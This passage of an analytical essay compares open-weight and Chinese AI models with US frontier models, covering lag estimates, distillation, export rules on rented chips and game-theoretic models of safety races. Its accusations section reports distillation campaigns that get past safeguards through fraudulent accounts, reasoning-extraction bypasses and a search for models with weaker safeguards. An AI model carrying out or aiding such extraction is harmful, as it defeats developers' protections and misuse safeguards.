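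Kimi K3 did far worse in cyber skills. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall in a British and American test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI called the comparison preliminary because its estimate for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while its estimates for the other models came from many more.

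Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing also varies with the index. In late November it had 47 points on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware. (Artificial Analysis' November comparison, used in the earlier table, gave K3.1 Pro 46.) This 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with earlier, smaller gaps, because Artificial Analysis has since adopted harder tests. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April, and Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report from September in which the gap was 3 points. On Raschka's fixed scale, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been.

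Neither kind of index measures the gap accurately on its own. An old test stops separating models once they all do well, as on a CAISI mathematics test where GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A new test separates them again, but test-makers tend to add skills that leaders have recently gained and followers have had less time to work on. Cloutier and colleagues therefore rescored models era by era, with different benchmarks for each era. If followers catch up on each set of tests before it is replaced, the measured gap will keep closing and reopening even if their distance behind the leaders never changes.

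### Whether the lag is growing

yaroslavvb found a lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and two to three and a half months by June 2026. *How far behind are open models* reports the opposite trend, with the smallest gap around January 2025 and growth since then. Only a few weeks separate these starting points, but DeepSeek released R1 in between. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release. A trend that starts from V3 slopes steeply down, and one that starts from R1 is flat or rises.

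The lag also depends on which skills are measured. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* tracks 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, but in coding it fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other areas it grew moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show followers catching up even when their average lag has not changed. The prediction in Doubleword's title failed. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind.

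Mozilla's September report gives the most optimistic estimate for followers. It uses data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models trailed them by 4.4 months. It calculated that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that open-weight models handle tasks about 57% as long as closed models do. If both rates hold, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around the end of July 2027.

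That forecast depends heavily on the doubling times. If the doubling time for closed models is 3.6 months, as in the earlier examples, they improve faster than open-weight models and the gap widens. METR has also tested few open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model at the time was for a Kimi K2 version from November 2025, which managed tasks of 58 minutes. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

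Longer comparisons don't show clearly whether the lag is growing or shrinking either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months, and says the lag narrowed over two years. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no clear trend. They were 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Together, the measurements fit a lag that fluctuates around four to six months better than one that steadily grows or shrinks. If private benchmarks are more reliable, the lag is longer and the evidence that it has grown recently is stronger.

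### Which models count

All these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, but some followers don't publish their weights. By the scores Epoch AI lists, Meta's closed Muse Spark was 62 days behind when it came out in April 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released 12 days later, was about five months behind by the same strict count. Studies of open-weight models can therefore overstate how far behind the closest followers are. These studies can also include models that followers didn't make, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

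"Chinese" is also a poor substitute for "follower". Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost three months further behind than Moonshot's model. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, it found nearly the same lag from July 2024 onwards. Before that, the Chinese models were noticeably further behind, because Meta and others made the best open-weight models. Closed Chinese models aren't necessarily ahead of open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, below the 152 scored by the open Kimi K2.6.

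The lag of the best open-weight model can also hide individual developers' failures, because the developer with the best model changes over time. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. By Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, closed models had passed its level almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek already had a better open-weight model. Meta had lost ground since Llama 3.1, but this measure didn't show it because DeepSeek had replaced Meta as the developer of the best open-weight model. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracks, only 23 set a new record for open models. The typical open-weight model lags by more than any of the figures above.

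Leaders' unreleased models also make the lag harder to measure, as Raschka and Epoch AI both note. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for 114 days, the estimated delay between Mythos and Fable, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release would be 178 days instead of 64. But Moonshot must also have finished its model some time before releasing it, so release dates understate the lag only by however much longer the leader waits than the follower.

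### What a steady lag is compatible with

The series of measurements fits the view that followers settle at a steady distance behind the leaders better than it fits the view that they stall or the view that they catch up for good. If open-weight models had stopped improving once R1 caught up with o1-preview, they would have been almost 27 months behind by December 2026, and no measured gap is close to that. Followers also have not drawn level and stayed there, as they would if they could invent as fast as the leaders while still copying them.

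A steady lag is not enough to establish what keeps it steady. In the growth models described earlier, pure copiers, followers that also invent, and stalled imitators can all stay a constant distance behind. Rising budgets could also produce a constant lag. Two years may also be too short to distinguish a steady lag from a slowly changing one, because a single release can shift it by more than four months in a day.

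The gap in what models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Suppose that closed models handle 10-hour tasks and open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which is Mozilla's figure, open-weight models handle 5.7-hour tasks. A year later, at the same lag and pace, closed models handle 45-hour tasks and open-weight models 26-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from about 4 hours to 19. Open-weight models still handle tasks 57% as long as closed models do. If the doubling time for closed models shortens to 3.6 months and the lag stays at 4.4, that share falls to 43%.

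## How much followers depend on the leaders' models

A follower's lag alone isn't enough to determine how much it depends on the leaders. Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, provides better evidence. Researchers can repeat it with open-weight models and measure how much the student gains from its teacher. Leaders can also obstruct distillation, but they can't stop followers from using papers they have already published. They began seriously obstructing it in autumn 2026, so any heavy dependence on their models should start to become apparent.

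### From prompts to a trained model

A developer that wants to distil a model first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher model, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, but judging an essay takes a person or another model. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical collection has around a million prompts, and thinks that finding good ones is now often the hardest part.

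The training works the same way as pretraining. The student processes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the teacher's actual next token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty. Lambert thinks some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude because that statement appeared in the text they were trained to predict.

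In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens the teacher didn't output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, explains that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough for this, so a rival has to train on finished text. A leader that distils its own large model into a smaller one has the probabilities, as does anyone who distils an open-weight model.

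Much of the value of a reasoning model's output is in the written working before the answer. The leaders hide this working or show only a summary. Lambert says that followers get around this restriction, and that answers without the working would be very hard to train on. Both the extraction attempts and the leaders' defences therefore concentrate on the working.

Followers also use leaders' models to grade answers, clean data and write training tasks. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing of this kind, which many models can do. Losing access to one leader's model would matter less for these jobs than for copying that model's reasoning.

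### What passes to the student

Early attempts to imitate the leaders' models had disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the trained models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its knowledge or ability. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

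Since then, base models have become much better, and the teacher's text now often includes its reasoning, so a student can learn how to reach an answer as well as how to phrase one. DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling R1 into a series of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI lists the results as percentages of questions answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

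| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so raw scores there make the students look closer to R1 than they are. The smallest student keeps only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the largest keeps four-fifths. Even a small model can learn a method from worked solutions and apply it to routine problems. But a worked solution contains few of the facts needed for a different science question, and a small model can store fewer facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch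 AI treats as distilled from larger ones, are also weaker at recalling knowledge.

Model size limits distillation less for the strongest followers, whose models are enormous. A student model as large as Kimi K3 has ample capacity to learn what a teacher could pass on, but its developer still has to pay to pretrain it.

Epoch AI estimated that, without distillation, a model would have needed several times more pretraining to match the students' scores on GPQA and at least hundreds of times more to match their scores on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts so large a difference between two tests, so it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model is probably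 several times smaller. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would reduce a tenfold compute shortage but not eliminate it.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A distilled model may surpass its teacher, because developers can train it on only the teacher's correct answers. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1 argued that it can't, which would be true if the student reproduced its teacher's typical answer, mistakes included. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 60% of its attempts. If the developer asks for four attempts at each problem, it will get at least one correct solution to about 97% of the problems. The student won't necessarily solve 97% of new ones, but its training examples are better than the teacher's average work. A developer can also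 combine several teachers, using each for what it does best.

Reinforcement learning removes the ceiling more completely, because the model learns from its own attempts and a check of their results. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the real leaps in capability come from this stage, and that a teacher's answers mainly give the model a start. That start is useful because a model that always fails has no success to learn from. If a student solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%, so the developer gets a usable signal about 70 times as often for the same compute.

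A follower without a teacher could get that start by using more compute or by paying experts. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a plain pretrained model. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behavior. American companies pay experts in medicine, finance and other fields billions of dollars to solve tasks and write down their reasoning, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese companies couldn't do the same with experts at home. They distil because it is much cheaper. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils, so Beren has an interest in this argument.

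Some student models have outperformed their teachers. An earlier Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Interconnects attributes largely to good distillation inside Anthropic. Kimi K3 may be another case. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks that Moonshot reported, and Anthropic says that Moonshot trained on answers from Opus models. If both claims are right, a follower outperformed at least one model in its teacher's family, though on benchmarks the follower chose.

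A follower whose model surpasses its teacher model may still be behind, because the leader has usually released a newer model by then. The follower needs a new teacher model, or a method of its own, for each new kind of skill. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics. In the same piece, he argues that distillation contributes a shrinking share of final performance overall because reinforcement learning now contributes more.

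Teams that build fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to improve them by switching to the strongest available teacher (the model that generates the training text), and a smaller model often works better. Followers may therefore not need the newest Claude or GPT. Thinking Machines, an American follower, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It could do so lawfully, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

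### The accusations

Just Security reports that in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

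The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, are far larger.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

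These exchanges total about 190 million, or "nearly 200 million" in press reports, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The counts cover periods of such different lengths that they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

An exchange also doesn't always produce a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those replies for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design. These are all forms of dependence, but serving Claude's answers to customers doesn't in itself improve a company's own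 model.

Even so, the companies probably had more than enough text for distillation. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns, so 190 million exchanges would contain roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If only one exchange in a hundred was useful, the companies together would still have had at least about five times that amount. A defence that only reduces the volume would therefore have to reduce it enormously, and one that spoils the content could work better.

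OpenAI's accusation concerns a much smaller campaign. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. The operators sent 16,000 of these requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't reveal how many requests succeeded. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The weakness was real, since independent researchers had found related ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers' attacks stopped working after they reported them.

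Moonshot had been offering Kimi K3 since 16 July, so the burst of requests eight days later can't explain that model. In July, Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This denial predates both companies' September reports. It addresses only the source of K3's performance, and a model with a better architecture can also have learned from Claude's answers.

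The most specific charge is the White House adviser's claim that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to make K3, and it looks doubtful. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its older Opus models and only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai. Z.ai wanted Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. It then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

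### How much of the progress it explains

American officials make the strongest claim of dependence. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

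An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times published both opinions in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, along with Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents.

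The review shows that the practice is widespread and often open. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, though none instructs companies to distil American models. But most of the examples concern small or specialised models, so they can't show how much of Kimi K3's or GLM-5.3's capability came from distillation.

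In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He thought the larger Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns could meaningfully improve post-training but were still not crucial. His judgement of DeepSeek needs revising, because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges from the company in two weeks. Lambert also argued that a developer that obtains good answers still has months of filtering and reinforcement learning to do, and that answers from an unfamiliar teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. That argument still holds for the larger number of exchanges.

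Distillation may also make a follower less dependent on the leaders' models later. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If a distilled model speeds up its developer's research, copying has raised the follower's own innovation rate i, and a later block on distillation would not undo that. The Shanghai warning describes the opposite effect, that distillation weakens a developer's ability to invent, and both effects could occur in the same company.

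Everyone involved has a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI are accusing competitors, and Lambert has built open models with distilled data. Even if the followers were fully candid, they might not know how their models would have turned out without a teacher model, because few can afford to train a flagship model twice.

### The crackdown on distillation

Blocking followers from training on the leaders' models comes closer to an experiment on how much they depend on those models. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, looks for coordinated accounts, blocks suspicious requests and can require users to verify their identity. With Fable 5.1 it also made it harder for new accounts to alter the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning. The American agencies recommend that companies also vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning or send suspected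 distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have enforced their rules more aggressively since September, according to SBS News, a South Korean broadcaster summarising a report in *The Information*. Chinese developers told *The Information* that suspicious questions now get shallower answers, and that some OpenAI models give worse answers to accounts that ask too much in an hour. Employees of Chinese companies said it was nearly impossible to obtain the best American models' complete reasoning. Their employers have teams looking for other ways to learn from those models.

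Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. Another said that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. Meta is itself a follower by most measures, so Moonshot can now learn from another follower.

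Inside DeepSeek, one source said, staff estimated that a complete block would widen the company's lag behind the best American models from three to six months to nine. The estimate is conditional, since followers still get something from the leaders' models. If nine months is where the lag would settle, the formula for a steady lag shows how much copying the staff expected to lose. With the follower's own innovation rate unchanged,

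new φ / old φ = (e^(g × old lag) − 1) / (e^(g × new lag) − 1)

where the lags are in years. With g at 2.3, as in the earlier examples, a rise from six months to nine means that φ falls to 47% of its old value. A rise from three months to nine means that it falls to 17%. Distillation would then provide between about half and five-sixths of DeepSeek's copying speed, with papers, hiring and other companies' open-weight models providing the rest.

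Distillation's share of DeepSeek's total progress depends on how much DeepSeek invents itself. If DeepSeek only copied, the share would be the same half to five-sixths. If half its progress came from its own inventions, the share would be 27% to 42%. If the frontier grows tenfold a year, three to six extra months of lag are equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in compute, near the low end of what "several-fold" could mean in Epoch AI's guess. The agreement is encouraging, but one number is an anonymous second-hand estimate and the other is a weak guess.

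### The rule on rented computing power

A second restriction came before the effects of the first were clear. On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule on advanced chips in foreign data centres, which took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule still allows these rentals but requires a licence when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

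The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum, 750 of them would take about five months to train R1. A training run ten times larger would take over four years. A follower below the limit could still run useful experiments, but it couldn't train a new flagship model.

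The rule covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's owner may need permission if it later uses its chips for a covered Chinese customer. Separate licensing requirements cover shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Some operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA, and the department will decide case by case.

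Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more, but only if the company loses all its overseas access. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. *The Information* reported that Moonshot had already given up a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. It is looking for computing power in Europe.

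Longer intervals between releases would raise a follower's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If each model is three months behind at release and the follower releases nothing in between, its lag averages six months when it releases a model every six months and nine months when it releases one every twelve. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro reduce the difference.

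### Separating the two causes

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences will hurt sooner than the rule, because they affect the post-training of intermediate models, while the rule threatens the large pretraining runs behind flagships. That is plausible, but Z.ai's autumn releases don't fit it neatly. The company released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, but its flagship, GLM-5.5, was delayed. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model GLM-5.4 is built on, and a jump that large might cause a delay for ordinary reasons. Google, with far more compute and nobody blocking it, missed its own date for a flagship in June.

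The dates better separate the effects of the rule from those of the defences. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave some existing suppliers 90 days, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was not nearly ready by then. The defences could explain at least part of that. The further delay that one source expects, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, would be mainly due to the rule. DeepSeek's nine months concern only distillation and Moonshot's twelve months only computing power, so it would be a mistake to add them together or treat either as a forecast for Chinese AI in general.

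All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, often one per claim. Employees may find it easier to blame Washington or Anthropic for a delay than to blame their own planning. One researcher at a large Chinese company told *The Information* "we're finished" and said many colleagues wanted to leave AI training. These comments are evidence of low morale, but weak evidence of what the company's next model will be able to do.

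Public measurements show no slowdown so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, well after the crackdown began, and was only 64 days behind. But Moonshot probably collected much of its training data before September, and any effect of the crackdown takes at least as long to appear as a model takes to train. Models released from early 2027 will be more informative.

Comparing followers with one another would help more than tracking their average. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If the defences against distillation are the main reason followers lose ground, all four should fall back, since Anthropic accuses all four of distilling Claude on a large scale. If the rule on foreign data centres is the main reason, Moonshot and Alibaba should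 fall back more than the other two. Mistral, Meta and Thinking Machines provide a further comparison because that rule doesn't cover them.

Among Chinese developers, the size of the parent company may matter too. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the blog Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects), predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have their own data from videos and devices. Anthropic's figures complicate this, since the heaviest user it found was Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in China.

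The three views of catch-up predict different paths for followers that lose most of their access to the leaders' models. If followers settle at a steady distance behind the leaders, their lag should rise through 2027, more slowly each quarter, and level off at perhaps nine months. If followers are stuck imitating the leaders, the lag should keep rising by nearly a month every month, even after they have had time to hire experts and build their own training tasks. If followers already invent a good deal themselves, they should lose little ground and be able to gain new skills before they could learn them from any leader's model.

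A lag that barely moves would be ambiguous, because followers may have found other models to distill. Anthropic's counts of suspect exchanges could help resolve this. If those exchanges fall sharply across the leading companies and the lag stays near four months, the followers didn't need the leaders' answers very much. If the exchanges continue at millions a day, the block has failed and the followers' dependence remains untested. New skills, such as research-level physics, will be the most revealing, because distillation should help most there and a follower can't fall back on answers it collected before September.

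The computing rule could make the comparison harder to interpret from February onwards, since a company that loses both its teacher model and its chips might fall behind for either reason. The rule could also change what followers can do in the long run. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks a move to domestic chips could leave China's developers less vulnerable to later restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

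## Why followers might adopt safety practices or drop them

A follower that copies a better way to train reasoning models gets a higher benchmark score, and customers can see the improvement within days. If it copies a leader's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, its score stays the same and its next model comes out later. Models of catch-up growth assume that a follower gains from whatever it copies, so they are of little use for explaining safety practice. Some in the industry expect competition to spread good safety practice, while many game theorists expect it to weaken it. Sociologists and political scientists put more emphasis on the influence of governments, customers and professions.

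### Competition that raises standards

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of the view that safety practices spread from leaders to rivals. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee that the safety measures in Claude 2 were a contribution towards a "race to the top" on safety, and that he hoped they would inspire other companies to set even higher standards. That November, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, he applied the phrase to safety frameworks and hoped that companies and countries would "build off each others' ideas". Anthropic (2026) defines the race as one that gives companies an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them.

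One reason followers might adopt a safety framework is that frameworks are public and take little work to copy. Amodei spent 10–20% of his time for three months on Anthropic's first framework, and a co-founder spent half of theirs, which together is about two months of one person's work. A follower could need less time because it can start from the published text. Anthropic itself had taken up a suggestion from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

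Customers and staff are also supposed to push followers to adopt safety practices. A bank that fears an embarrassing failure may prefer a supplier that publishes its tests, and researchers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a company that does no such testing. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting a race on safety among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees".

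Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, but both are leaders. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months, about four times as long as open-weight models have recently taken to match closed ones in capability. The essay also distinguishes between pressing developers to be safer and ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. A race to the top could raise the average standard without improving the practices of the least careful developer, which may be the one that matters most for a danger such as biological weapons.

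Anthropic does not claim that competition alone is enough. Amodei called frameworks a prototype for regulation, and in 2023 he asked the Senate for mandatory testing. By 2026 the company was less confident about what a single developer could do. It had put safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place at reasonable cost, but thought some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that calls protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

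Copying a framework's text also leaves out part of what made it work. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped design the idea, one original goal was to create urgency inside the company. Under a policy that treats training a more capable model as unsafe until certain protections exist, managers who want that model have to build the protections. The same policy won't create that urgency at a follower whose managers don't expect to obey it.

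### A race in which safety costs time

On the opposing view, followers have reason to drop safety practices because a developer bears all the losses from delaying a release, while other people bear most of the harm if its model helps a criminal. If a company is four months behind, two extra months of testing before each release would put it six months behind. Leaders are also under pressure to release quickly, since first place changes hands so often. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that countries and companies shouldn't race, assumes that racing means sacrificing some safety for an advantage.

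*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a model that most later work starts from. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. When e is 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

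Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε·se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

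s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If a team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01, and since a win is worth about 0.5, it would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.005, because it already had a 0.5 chance of winning, and those wins would now be 0.01 more likely to end in disaster.

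If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses the safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ, the leader's advantage in capability. This stops being worthwhile for the runner-up when the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. The table shows the probability of disaster that the paper's formulas imply.

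| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they have to plan for the average case. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But full information isn't always the most dangerous condition. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the third row, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. AI developers now have close to full information, because testing firms rank new models soon after release.

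In the model, weaker teams take fewer precautions when teams know only their own capability. In the second row's race, a team with capability 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25. When teams know everything, a close follower makes the leader less careful, even though the follower never wins. A leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but lowers it to 0.25 if the follower closes half the gap.

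Several assumptions make the model a poor fit for fast followers. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a reckless team in second place does no direct harm, but real followers release their systems too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts all firms equally. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI that escapes human control, but a developer whose open-weight model helps someone attack a hospital's computers may lose very little.

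Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but their method extends to it. Suppose that e is 1 and that a winner whose AI causes a disaster loses only a share d of its prize. Safety then falls to

s = µ/n − (1 − d)/d

or to zero if this is negative. With two teams and µ = 2, teams that would lose the whole prize take full precautions. If they would lose 80% of it, they choose a safety level of 0.75, and if they would lose half or less, they take no precautions at all. A fairly modest gap between private and public harm can therefore matter as much as the intensity of the race.

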